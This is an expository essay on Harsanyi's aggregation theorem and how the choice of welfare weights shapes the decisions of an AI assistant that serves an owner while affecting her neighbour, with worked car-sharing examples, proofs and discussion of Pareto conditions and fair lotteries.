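# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the choice of welfare weights for AI assistants

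## The decision an assistant faces and the ideas needed to state it

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics that John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns choices made on behalf of several people who want different things. Under its assumptions, the chooser scores each option by multiplying each person's utility (a number for how good that person considers the outcome) by a constant for that person, then adding up the results. These constants are the welfare weights, and the theorem does not give their values. This is a practical gap for the builders of AI assistants. An assistant that makes bookings, sends messages and buys things for one person constantly affects other people, and somebody has to decide how much those others count.

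Suppose Ann owns such an assistant, and it handles bookings for a car she shares with her neighbour Bob. Bob is one of the "other people affected", meaning everyone besides the owner whom the assistant's actions affect. Ann and Bob both want the car on Saturday, and the assistant can book the day in three ways.

| Option | Who has the car | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ann, all day | 1 | 0 |
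| Y | Ann in the morning, Bob in the afternoon | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Z | Bob, all day | 0 | 1 |

For each person, 1 marks the best of the three options and 0 the worst. The 0.6 and the 0.7 need more explanation, but the table already shows the difficulty.

The least controversial rule for acting on behalf of two people is to do what they agree on. Ann ranks X above Y above Z, and Bob ranks them in the opposite order, so they disagree about every pair of options. An assistant that acted only on unanimous preferences would have no basis for choosing among the three.

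Agreement between Ann and Bob can still rule out some options. Suppose a designer who wants to look fair has the assistant toss a coin, with heads for X and tails for Z. Ann and Bob then each have an even chance of 1 and an even chance of 0, which averages 0.5. Y gives Ann 0.6 and Bob 0.7, so both prefer Y to the coin toss. Their agreement also rules out many biased coins. If X comes up with probability p, Ann's average is p and Bob's is 1 − p, so for any p from 0.3 to 0.6, Y is at least as good for both of them and better for at least one. At p = 0.8 they disagree, since Ann prefers the gamble (0.8 against 0.6) and Bob prefers Y (0.7 against 0.2).

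A designer who rejects the coin flip can still have the assistant choose X or Z outright without going against anything Ann and Bob agree on, so Y is not necessarily the right answer.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

In this literature, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A coin toss between X and Z is a lottery, and so is a sure thing, which has one outcome with probability 1. Most ordinary choices involve lotteries. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives the example of someone leaving for work when sun and rain are equally likely. She is sure to stay dry if she takes an umbrella and has an even chance of getting wet if she doesn't. The assistant also chooses a lottery when it books the morning for Ann, because she might come back late or the battery might be flat.

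The argument against the coin needs to justify its use of averages, because it assumes Ann should care about an average of 0.5 when the coin will give her either the whole day or nothing. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern provided a justification in the 1940s. They proved that a person whose preferences among lotteries obey four axioms ranks the lotteries as if by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. In plain words, the axioms are as follows.

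- Completeness: given any two lotteries, Ann finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. If both hold, she is indifferent. "They can't be compared" is not among the allowed answers.
- Transitivity: if she finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then she finds the first at least as good as the third.
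- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both leaves her preference as it was. Ann prefers a morning with the car to no car. Add to each a 10 percent chance that a friend turns up and drives her to the coast instead, and she should still prefer the one with the car.
- Continuity: if she prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, then some gamble between the first and the third, with a high enough chance of the first, beats the second, and another gamble, with a low enough chance of the first, loses to it. So no disaster is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

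There is also a technical assumption that a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is equivalent to the single lottery obtained by multiplying the probabilities.

The best-known argument for transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money repeatedly. Someone who is willing to trade A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, can make both trades and then pay to get A back. She then has what she started with, minus the money, and can repeat the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of this argument. Completeness is more disputed, because many philosophers think a person can reasonably have no view about some pairs of options.

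### How to find a person's utility

The axioms also provide a way to measure utility. Suppose Ann has Y, the morning, for certain, and is offered a gamble in its place that gives her X with some probability and Z otherwise. She takes the gamble if the chance of X is 90 percent and keeps her morning if it is 10 percent. At some chance in between she is indifferent, and for Ann that is 60 percent, which gives the 0.6 in the table. Bob is offered the same gamble with the prizes reversed, since Z is his best outcome and X his worst, and he is indifferent when the chance of Z is 70 percent.

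The numbers this procedure produces are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. The 0.6 describes which bets Ann would take. Whether it also measures how happy the morning makes her is disputed.

Once each outcome has a utility, the ranking of every lottery follows. Suppose Ann faces an even chance of Y or Z. She is indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of X and a 40 percent chance of Z, so independence lets her substitute that lottery for Y. She then has a 30 percent chance of X and a 70 percent chance of Z, so the original lottery has utility 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the averaging involves only repeated substitution and the ordinary rules for multiplying and adding probabilities.

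The method can also assign utilities to options better or worse than any on the first list. Suppose the assistant could give Ann the car for the whole weekend, which she prefers to X, and she is indifferent between X for sure and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the weekend and a 20 percent chance of Z. The weekend then has a utility of 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Something worse than Z, such as a fine for parking the car in the wrong place, has a utility below zero. If she is indifferent between Z for sure and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of X and an 80 percent chance of the fine, the fine has a utility of −0.25.

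The utilities 0 for Z and 1 for X were arbitrary choices, so 0 doesn't mean that Z has no value, and 1 isn't the highest possible utility. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 4 and add 1, X, Y and Z become 5, 3.4 and 1. The coin toss between X and Z then averages 3, still below the 3.4 for Y. A gamble with a 70 percent chance of X and a 30 percent chance of Z averages 3.8, above Y, as it was on the old scale (0.7 against 0.6). Every comparison between bets comes out the same on both scales, so asking Ann about bets can't show that one scale is right and the other wrong.

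This freedom does not extend to squaring Ann's original numbers. Squaring gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps her order of preference among the three options. But the coin toss now averages 0.5 and beats Y, although Ann told the assistant she prefers Y to the coin toss. The only changes that preserve every expected-utility ranking are multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant. The ratios between the gaps in a person's utilities are therefore meaningful, but the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

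Each person's scale is arbitrary and set separately, so the numbers in the table can't be compared between people. The bets don't establish that Bob's 0.7 for Y is more than Ann's 0.6. An interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, needs something that neither person's preferences contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares this to grades, where an A in differential equations is the same grade as an A in basket weaving but not the same achievement.

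The case against the coin toss still holds, because it depends only on comparing Ann's 0.5 with her own 0.6 and Bob's 0.5 with his own 0.7. If we multiply all of Bob's numbers by ten, the coin gives him 5 and Y gives him 7, so Y is still better for him.

### Agreement, and the theorem

To decide for two people, the assistant needs a single ranking of lotteries, called the social ranking. The theorem depends on how that ranking treats agreement between them. The rule that excluded the coin is strong Pareto, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this rule, one lottery is socially better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Under a second rule, Pareto indifference, two lotteries rank equally in the social ranking if everyone is indifferent between them.

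Pareto indifference is stronger than it sounds, and some people object to one of its implications. Suppose a friend might lend Ann and Bob a second car. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both of them have a car all day or neither does. In another, a coin decides between X and Z. Each lottery gives Ann an even chance of a full day's driving, and Bob the same. If each cares only about their own Saturday, both are indifferent between the two lotteries. The social ranking must then be indifferent too, even though the second lottery always leaves one neighbour at home while the other drives and the first never does.

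According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, a handbook survey of the field, the core version of Harsanyi's theorem needs no stronger condition on agreement than this one. In a sentence: if Ann and Bob each rank lotteries by expected utility, the social ranking does so too, and it satisfies Pareto indifference, then the social ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of their VNM utilities,

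$$U = w_{\text{Ann}}\,u_{\text{Ann}} + w_{\text{Bob}}\,u_{\text{Bob}},$$

give or take a constant that affects no choice. Here U is the social utility function, the function whose expected value the assistant maximises when it decides for both of them, and the two w's are the welfare weights. Pareto indifference alone would permit a weight of zero or even a negative one, which would have the assistant working against somebody. Strong Pareto allows the designer to take both weights as positive.

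Peitler and Schlag (2024) observe in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi showed social welfare to be a weighted sum but did not identify the weights, and they add axioms to determine them. In Ann and Bob's case, the assistant's choice depends on the weights. If each has a weight of 1, X scores 1, Y scores 1.3 and Z scores 1, so the assistant splits the day. If Ann has a weight of 2 and Bob has a weight of 1, X scores 2, Y scores 1.9 and Z scores 1, so Ann gets the car and Bob stays at home. With either set of weights, the assistant meets every condition of the theorem and never picks a lottery when another on offer is better for both neighbours.

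Which of the two assistants should a designer build? Ann chose the assistant, perhaps pays for it, and may expect it to take her side, as she would expect of a lawyer. Bob agreed to none of this but shares the car. The assistants differ in their owner ratio, Ann's welfare weight divided by Bob's, which is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. This ratio is meaningful only if Ann's and Bob's utilities are measured in a common unit, because doubling all of Ann's utilities has the same effect on the sum as doubling her weight.

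### Where the theorem comes from

Harsanyi was writing soon after the economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that, with three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. Arrow considered only options with certain outcomes. Harsanyi brought in lotteries, first in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953), a two-page article that sketched an impartial observer, an imagined judge with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. The 1955 paper returned to the observer and added the aggregation theorem, which assumed Pareto indifference, with the stronger condition left to a footnote. According to Mongin and Pivato, the two papers did not clearly belong to either welfare economics or social choice theory, and economists took a while to see that they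 had changed both. Philosophers took longer, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the unfamiliar mathematics probably put them off.

Writers on AI took up the theorem because they faced the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists among the open questions how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a robot or other agent that serves two principals, the people it acts for, and notes that on Harsanyi's approach the question of priority comes down to choosing the two weights. It then proves that fixed weights are no longer the best policy when the principals hold different beliefs about the world. Engineers also use the theorem. In *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), on the control of systems with many agents, comparisons between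 people enter the calculation through the weights.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify four assumptions behind most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably on human values. One is that AI systems should maximise people's aggregate preferences. They reject this assumption and argue that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards for its role, negotiated by the people with a stake in the assistant.

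## Deriving the weighted sum

The exact statement starts from two fixed lists. One is a finite list of outcomes, and the other is a list of people, numbered 1 to n, whose preferences stay as they are. Each person ranks all lotteries over the outcomes, and there is also one social ranking of the same lotteries, which in Ann's case is the ranking her assistant acts on. In this setting, Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, needs three assumptions:

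- Every person's ranking obeys the four VNM axioms.
- The social ranking obeys them too.
- The social ranking satisfies Pareto indifference.

The first two assumptions guarantee a VNM utility function for each person, $u_1$ to $u_n$, and another, $U$, for the social ranking. The conclusion is that there are constants $c$ and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

$$U(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(x),$$

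where the sum adds up, over all n people, each person's weight times that person's utility.

The same equation holds for lotteries, with expected utilities in place of utilities.

None of the assumptions involves addition. On their face, they leave open whether U is the product of the individual utilities, the lowest of them, or something else. The equation also holds on any choice of VNM scales, since putting Ann's utilities on a larger scale only shrinks her weight to match.

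The fixed lists limit the result. If Bob's tastes change, the theorem has to be applied again, and the new weights may differ from the old ones. Under utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, the weights aren't supposed to depend on people's tastes. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin 2008) treats this dependence as one of the main objections to using the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism.

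### A proof with two coins

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the weighted sum from a pair of coin tosses. They divide fruit between two people, but the argument also works with cars. It needs outcomes in which Ann's and Bob's shares can vary independently, so suppose the friend's second car is available. Each neighbour can then have a car all day, for half the day or not at all, whatever the other gets, and each cares only about their own Saturday. Ann's utility is 1 for a full day, 0.6 for the morning and 0 for no car. Bob's is 1 for a full day, 0.7 for the afternoon and 0 for no car.

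We set social utility to 0 when neither neighbour has a car and to 1 when both have one all day. Let w be the social utility of X, where Ann has a car all day and Bob has none, and let v be the social utility of Z, where Bob has a car all day and Ann has none. We don't know w or v, but we want to express the social utility of Y, the split day, in terms of them.

Now compare two coin tosses.

| Toss | Heads | Tails |
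|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann has the morning and Bob has the afternoon | Neither has a car |
| Apart | Ann has the morning and Bob has no car | Ann has no car and Bob has the afternoon |

In both tosses Ann has an even chance of the morning and Bob has an even chance of the afternoon. Both neighbours are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto indifference the tosses have the same social utility. This is half the social utility of Y, because the Together toss gives Y half the time and an outcome with social utility 0 the other half.

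The Apart toss takes one more step. Ann is indifferent between the morning and a 60 percent chance of a full day, and if Bob has no car in either case, he is indifferent too. So "Ann has the morning and Bob has no car" must have the same social utility as a lottery with a 60 percent chance of X and a 40 percent chance that neither has a car, which is 0.6w. By the same reasoning, "Ann has no car and Bob has the afternoon" has social utility 0.7v. Putting the two tosses equal gives

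$$\tfrac12 U(Y) = \tfrac12(0.6\,w) + \tfrac12(0.7\,v), \quad\text{so}\quad U(Y) = 0.6\,w + 0.7\,v.$$

This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's, with weights w and v. The same argument applied to "both have a car all day" gives w + v = 1. If w and v are both a half, Y scores 0.65 and X and Z score 0.5 each, so the assistant splits the day. If w is two thirds and v is one third, X scores 0.67 and Y scores 0.63, so the assistant gives Ann the car. These are the two assistants from the previous section, on a smaller scale.

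The critical essay *Harsanyi's trick* makes its case with holidays. Suppose we judge holidays only by distance and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and we like a trip of maximum distance and zero length exactly as much as a stay at home of maximum length. Add lotteries over holidays, value them by expected value, and define the distance and length of a lottery as the averages over its possible outcomes. Then the value of a holiday is its distance plus its length. But if we had measured distance by its logarithm, the same argument would have ranked the same holidays differently. The essay traces the problem to the definition of a lottery's distance and length as averages. This is a substantive assumption, because it forces the value of an average holiday to equal the average value of the holidays. That rules out, for instance, an extra kilometre mattering less on a long trip.

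I don't think the charge applies to Ann's 0.6. That number is the lowest chance of a full day for which she would give up her morning, so nobody stipulated how it should behave in lotteries, and its logarithm would misdescribe her bets. The charge is stronger against versions of the theorem whose numbers measure how good a life is, because such a measure needn't average over lotteries the way VNM utility does. The essay is right, though, that Pareto indifference is the demanding premise. It covers lotteries as well as sure outcomes, and the coin proof depends on that.

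### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

The coin proof needed a second car because with only one, Ann and Bob can't both have a full day, and the social scale loses its top end. The Together and Apart tosses also use outcomes that aren't among X, Y and Z, such as a Saturday when nobody uses the car. Harsanyi's 1955 proof has a similar weakness. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, it relies on an unstated assumption that, roughly, any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk keep it in their own presentation, arguing that ethical theory can consider merely possible situations.

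Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the assumption precisely as Independent Prospects. For each person, there must be two lotteries such that this person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. This is less demanding than free recombination, and Ann and Bob meet it with a single car. Bob is indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of Z and a 30 percent chance of X, since his utility is 0.7 for both. Ann prefers Y, since her utility is 0.6 for Y and 0.3 for the lottery. The condition fails for a couple who rank every lottery alike, because whenever one of them is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the other.

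The theorem holds without the condition, but the weights may no longer be unique. d'Aspremont and Mongin credit Zoltan Domotor (1979) and Kim Border (1981) with showing that Harsanyi did not need the condition, and Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984) also proves the theorem without it. Peitler and Schlag list thirteen extensions and variations of the theorem published between 1979 and 2005.

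### A proof with vectors

Hänni gives a short proof, inspired by one the economist Peter Hammond published in 1992, that works for any finite list of outcomes. We write a utility function as a row of numbers, one for each outcome, and a lottery as a row of probabilities. To get an expected utility, we multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products.

Here is a case small enough to check by hand, again with the friend's car available.

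| | Both drive all day | Only Ann drives | Only Bob drives | Neither drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A shift in probability | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If we multiply each entry in the bottom row by the matching entry in Ann's row and add the products, we get 0. The same is true for Bob's row, and the bottom row itself adds up to 0. So if a lottery gives all four outcomes some chance, we can add a small enough multiple of the bottom row to its probabilities and get another lottery that Ann and Bob like exactly as much as the first. For example, if each outcome has a 25 percent chance, adding a quarter of the bottom row gives a coin toss between "both" and "neither", and subtracting a quarter gives a coin toss between "only Ann" and "only Bob". These are the Together and Apart tosses, with full days in place of half days.

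To prove the general case, we look for a shift of this kind in U. We can split any row U into two parts, U = S + R. S is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. R is a remainder at right angles to each person's row and to a row of ones, so multiplying R by any of those rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives 0. The split is like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. We have to show that R is zero.

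1. Take the lottery p that gives every outcome the same probability.
2. Let q = p + εR, with ε a positive number small enough that no probability in q is negative. The entries of R add up to 0, so the probabilities in q still add up to 1, and q is a lottery.
3. Between p and q, each person's expected utility changes by ε times the product of that person's row with R, which is 0. Everybody is indifferent.
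4. By Pareto indifference, the expected value of U can't change either. But it changes by ε times the product of U with R. The S part contributes nothing to that product, so what remains is ε times the sum of the squares of R's entries.
5. A sum of squares is 0 only if every entry is 0. So R is zero and U = S.

If there were a remainder, the social ranking would respond to a change that left every person indifferent.

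A rule with a remainder is easy to write and would tempt some designers. Suppose the assistant adds up the neighbours' utilities and subtracts half the gap between them, to favour equal outcomes. The four outcomes in the table then score 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. S is Ann's utility plus Bob's, minus 0.25, and R is a quarter of the bottom row. The assistant scores the toss between "both" and "neither" at 1 and the toss between "only Ann" and "only Bob" at 0.5. The neighbours are indifferent between the two tosses, but many people would agree with the assistant's ranking.

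The assistant's next choice is harder to defend. Replace the first toss with a lottery that has only a 30 percent chance of "both" and otherwise gives "neither". This lottery scores 0.6, which still beats 0.5, so the assistant picks it. Ann and Bob each end up with a 30 percent chance of a day's driving when they could have had 50 percent. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns more generally that an AI may make a choice that everyone opposes if its utility function contains an extra term for equality. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want on reflection.)

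*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) gives an exact limit on how far a rule can stray from a weighted sum if it breaks the Pareto conditions only slightly. Let ε now be the largest amount by which U scores one lottery above another that everyone likes at least as much. Then some weighted sum plus a constant, with no negative weights, stays within ε/2 of U for every lottery. For the rule with the penalty for gaps, ε is 0.5, the difference between its scores for the two tosses, and the rule is never more than 0.25 away from Ann's utility plus Bob's minus 0.25. These figures depend on the scale of U, which runs from 0 to 2 here, so an ε of 0.5 is not small. If an assistant's violations are small on that scale, its rule is close to a weighted sum, and its designer has in effect chosen weights, whether or not anybody wrote them down.

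### The signs of the weights

Neither proof shows that the weights are positive. Hänni notes that ranking lotteries by minus the sum of everyone's utilities also satisfies Pareto indifference. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the same in both, so minus the sum is also the same.

In the original table for the car, which lists only X, Y and Z, no two different lotteries leave both Ann and Bob indifferent. Pareto indifference alone therefore rules out no social ranking that obeys the VNM axioms. Suppose an assistant scores X and Z at 1 and the compromise, Y, at 0. Its utility function is still a weighted sum, with a constant of 13/3 and a weight of −10/3 for each neighbour. It would prefer a coin toss between X and Z to splitting the day, although both neighbours prefer the split.

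Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* combines the economist John Weymark's results into a single theorem, in which each stronger condition on agreement narrows the possible signs of the weights.

| Condition | What it requires of the social ranking | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent, so is the social ranking | Any sign, including zero |
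| Semistrong Pareto | If everyone finds one lottery at least as good, so does the social ranking | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and the lottery is socially better if it is also better for someone | Positive |

Two comparisons establish the last row for Ann and Bob. First, compare Y with a lottery that gives a 70 percent chance of Z and a 30 percent chance of X. Bob is indifferent and Ann prefers Y by 0.6 to 0.3, so by strong Pareto Y must have the higher social utility. Bob's terms cancel in the difference, which leaves 0.3 times Ann's weight, so her weight must be positive. Next, compare Y with a 60 percent chance of X and a 40 percent chance of Z. Ann is indifferent and Bob prefers Y by 0.7 to 0.4, so his weight must be positive too. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that a social ranking obeys strong Pareto exactly when all the weights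 *can* be chosen positive. The word "can" is needed because some people may have identical preferences. If Ann had a twin who agreed with her about everything, u + u could also be written as 3u − u, which gives the twin a negative weight but leaves the social ranking unchanged.

An assistant that gave Bob zero weight would be careless about his interests rather than hostile to them. If Ann brings the car back with an empty battery, and plugging it in would leave her no worse off, the assistant would have no reason to plug it in. If Bob's weight were negative, it would leave the battery empty on purpose. Strong Pareto requires a positive weight for Bob, which gives the assistant a reason to plug the car in, however small that weight is.

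In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) applies the theorem to an AI agent that serves several people, and chooses Pareto indifference over the stronger conditions so that weights can be negative. Pitis argues that if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the agent should be free to do the opposite of what the sociopath wants. But a negative weight sets the agent against everything the sociopath wants, including harmless things. A designer worried about malicious wishes would do better to leave those wishes out of the person's utility function and keep the weight positive.

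Some readers will reject every condition in the table and agree only that the assistant should never go against a strict preference that everyone shares. That is enough to derive the weighted sum if there is at least one pair of lotteries that everyone strictly ranks the same way. The LessWrong post gives the argument. Suppose Ann and Bob are both indifferent between lotteries A and B, and both prefer Y to a coin toss between X and Z. If we mix a tiny chance of Y into A, and the same chance of the coin toss into B, both of them prefer the first mixture. The assistant must then prefer it too, however tiny the chance, so by continuity it can't rank B above A. Swapping the roles of A and B shows that it can't rank A above B either. This gives Pareto indifference, and therefore the weighted sum, although Bob's weight could still be zero.

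### Why the weights have to stay constant

The theorem gives each person a single weight that stays the same whatever the situation and whatever the agent plans to do. Pitis calls such weights context-free. A designer could easily miss that the weights are fixed, since it seems natural to give more weight to whoever is more involved in the matter at hand.

Suppose the assistant can pay for one repair to a garage that Ann and Bob share. In the designer's common unit, new paint is worth 10 to Ann and 100 to Bob, and a new roof is worth 15 to Ann and 150 to Bob. Both prefer the roof. But the designer has doubled Bob's weight for paint, because his windows face the garage, and Ann's weight for the roof, because she stores her things under it.

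| Repair | Ann | Bob | Total with equal weights | Total with shifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 10 | 100 | 110 | 10 + 2 × 100 = 210 |
| Roof | 15 | 150 | 165 | 2 × 15 + 150 = 180 |

The assistant paints the garage, even though the roof is worth one and a half times as much as the paint to both Ann and Bob. A fixed bias toward one of them can't produce this reversal. With constant positive weights the roof always wins, even if the assistant counts Ann fifty times as heavily as Bob. The numbers come from a comment under the LessWrong post, where the choice is between cures for two cancers, one that mostly affects men and one that mostly affects women. The same point came up in the discussion that followed, about a person whose utility always counts for more than everyone else's.

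Doubling Bob's weight on the paint would have been enough to cause the reversal (210 against 165). Favouring only the owner, and only in some matters, is no safer. Suppose the assistant counts Ann double in matters of money, because she pays for it, and counts both neighbours equally in matters of time. It has an hour in which it can either chase an insurance refund worth 10 to each of them or move the car's service to a weekday, which frees up driving time worth 14 to Ann and 12 to Bob. The refund scores 2 × 10 + 10 = 30 and the service scores 14 + 12 = 26, so the assistant chases the refund. Ann gets 4 less than she would have got from the service, even though the weights were meant to favour her.

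Adding a rule that the assistant must follow any preference its people share would break the VNM axioms, as a commenter under the LessWrong post points out. The commenter accepts that the rule would improve the AI's choices. Suppose there were a third way to spend the hour above, also concerning time, worth 20 to Ann and 8 to Bob, for a score of 28. The neighbours disagree on how this option compares with each of the others, so the scores decide. The refund beats it by 30 to 28, and it beats the service by 28 to 26. But the rule puts the service above the refund, so the assistant ranks the three options in a circle.

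Keeping money and time apart, so that no single decision involves both, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that on Monday the assistant can direct a refund to Ann or Bob, and it is worth 6 to Ann and 10 to Bob. Ann counts double in money, so she gets it, by 12 to 10. On Tuesday the assistant can give one of them a free slot with the car, worth 8 to Ann and 9 to Bob. They count equally in time, so Bob gets it. If gains on the two days simply add up, Ann finishes the week with 6 and Bob with 9. Had the assistant done the opposite on both days, Ann would have had 8 and Bob 10. A constant owner ratio of 1.5 would have produced this better result, since Bob would have won the refund by 10 to 9 and Ann the slot by 12 to 9.

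Another commenter under the post objected that a bad result being possible isn't enough, and asked how likely it is and how much harm it would do. That is a fair question about the garage, where the bad result required the two repairs to fall under different rules and depended on particular numbers. The Monday and Tuesday case only requires the assistant to trade Ann's gains against Bob's at one rate for money and another for time, and to make enough decisions of both kinds. An assistant that runs someone's errands all year will make hundreds of these decisions.

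The penalty for gaps also shifts the weights. When Ann is ahead of Bob, subtracting half the gap amounts to giving her a weight of 0.5 and him a weight of 1.5. When Bob is ahead, the weights swap.

A designer who wants the assistant to favour Ann more in some matters than in others can still partly do so with constant weights. If a matter is more important to Ann, her utilities should already differ more between outcomes there, and raising her weight as well would count that importance twice. The designer can also forbid some actions outright, such as opening Bob's post, and apply constant weights to the rest. But a ban can remove an option that both neighbours would have preferred, as when Bob is abroad and would gladly have Ann's assistant open a letter from the insurer.

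## Checking that the assumptions hold for an assistant

Each of the theorem's assumptions about the assistant and the people it serves can fail in a working system. The assistant, Ann and Bob must all rank lotteries by expected utility. They must also agree on the probabilities, because these are part of the definition of each lottery. The list of people and their preferences must stay the same while the assistant acts.

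### Fair coins

Suppose Saturday's trip takes the whole day, so nobody can split the car and only X and Z remain. With equal weights, X and Z score 1 each, and a coin toss between them scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the assistant has no reason to toss. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi in 1967. When two people have an equal claim to one thing, tossing for it seems better than handing it to one of them, because a toss gives both a chance.

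Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, take Diamond's side and cite a court case. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against favouritism. That reason is stronger for an assistant that works for Ann, because Bob can watch a coin toss but can't inspect the weights in her software.

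We can easily test whether an assistant shares Diamond's view by checking whether it picks the toss over X and also over Z. No welfare weights describe an assistant that does both, because under expected utility the toss scores the average of X and Z, which can't exceed both. If the weights favor the owner at all, the toss scores lower than X. For example, with an owner ratio of 1.1, X scores 1.1 and the toss scores 1.05.

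The same difficulty arises in bargaining. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines two agents who each want 90 percent of the universe, one for paperclips and the other for staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting must use a lottery, because either sure outcome leaves one of them with nothing. Ann and Bob could be in this position over the car. If we plot Ann's expected utility against Bob's, the lotteries between X and Z form a straight line. Maximising a weighted sum picks one end of the line or, with equal weights, makes every point on it tie, so no weights single out the middle.

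Another participant proposed tossing a coin to decide which of two expected-utility AIs to build. The first commenter replied that the two agents would then be picking the outcome themselves, with the coin and the AI only as their means of reaching it, and that the AI wouldn't embody what they jointly prefer. A designer could also give the neighbours equal weights and have the assistant break ties by tossing a coin, which the theorem permits. But the assistant wouldn't accept any loss to hold the toss. If waiting for the result lowered Bob's utility by 0.01, it would skip the toss and book the car for one of the neighbours.

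Harsanyi had two main replies to Diamond. The first was that anyone deciding for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Mongin and Pivato report that the economist Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's case tests whether the expected-utility axioms belong among those standards. The second was that chance already determines people's genes and upbringing, and Harsanyi asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than the natural one. Epstein and Segal agree that nobody should reshuffle genes at random, but they think this shows only that one random draw is enough. The second reply is also weak in Ann and Bob's case, because Bob is at a disadvantage as a result of Ann buying an assistant, and he never had a chance in a draw.

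The assistant needs a reason to stop after one toss. Suppose the coin gives Ann the car. The assistant still prefers a toss to simply giving Ann the car, so it tosses again and never books the car for anyone. Epstein and Segal answer that the assistant should remember that Bob has had his chance. In their example, adapted to the car, the day is worth 10 to whoever drives, and the assistant also has two cinema tickets to hand out. One ticket is worth 2 to either neighbour, and the pair is worth 3. The assistant multiplies the neighbours' expected utilities instead of adding them, which favours even chances. Its best plan is to toss for the car and give each neighbour a ticket, so each expects 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7.

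Suppose Ann wins the toss. An assistant that applies its rule afresh compares 12 × 2 = 24 for keeping to the plan with 10 × 3 = 30 for giving Bob both tickets, and it switches. If the neighbours had known this in advance, each would have expected only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If the assistant instead remembers the chances each neighbour had, its rule after the toss becomes the product of their utilities plus 12 times Ann's utility plus 2 times Bob's. That gives 172 for the plan and 156 for the switch, so the assistant keeps to the plan. An assistant can therefore value fair tosses without contradicting itself, but its priorities then depend on a record of who had which chances.

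There is often a simpler way to justify the toss. If Bob would rather lose a toss than have the assistant pass him over, these are different outcomes, and he can assign them different utilities. Suppose that for either neighbour, being passed over is worth 0, losing a fair toss is worth 0.2 and winning it is worth 1. The toss then gives each of them 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, for a total of 1.2, which ranks it above X and Z within the theorem. This works only to the extent that the people affected care about the procedure.

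If they don't care and the designer wants the toss anyway, the assistant must violate more than the independence axiom. Mongin and Pivato show that Diamond's preference also conflicts with a much weaker principle, that an option is better overall if it is better however chance turns out. Whichever way the coin lands, one neighbour drives and the other stays at home. If the assistant finds those two outcomes equally good, the version of this principle for indifference implies that the toss is as good as either of them.

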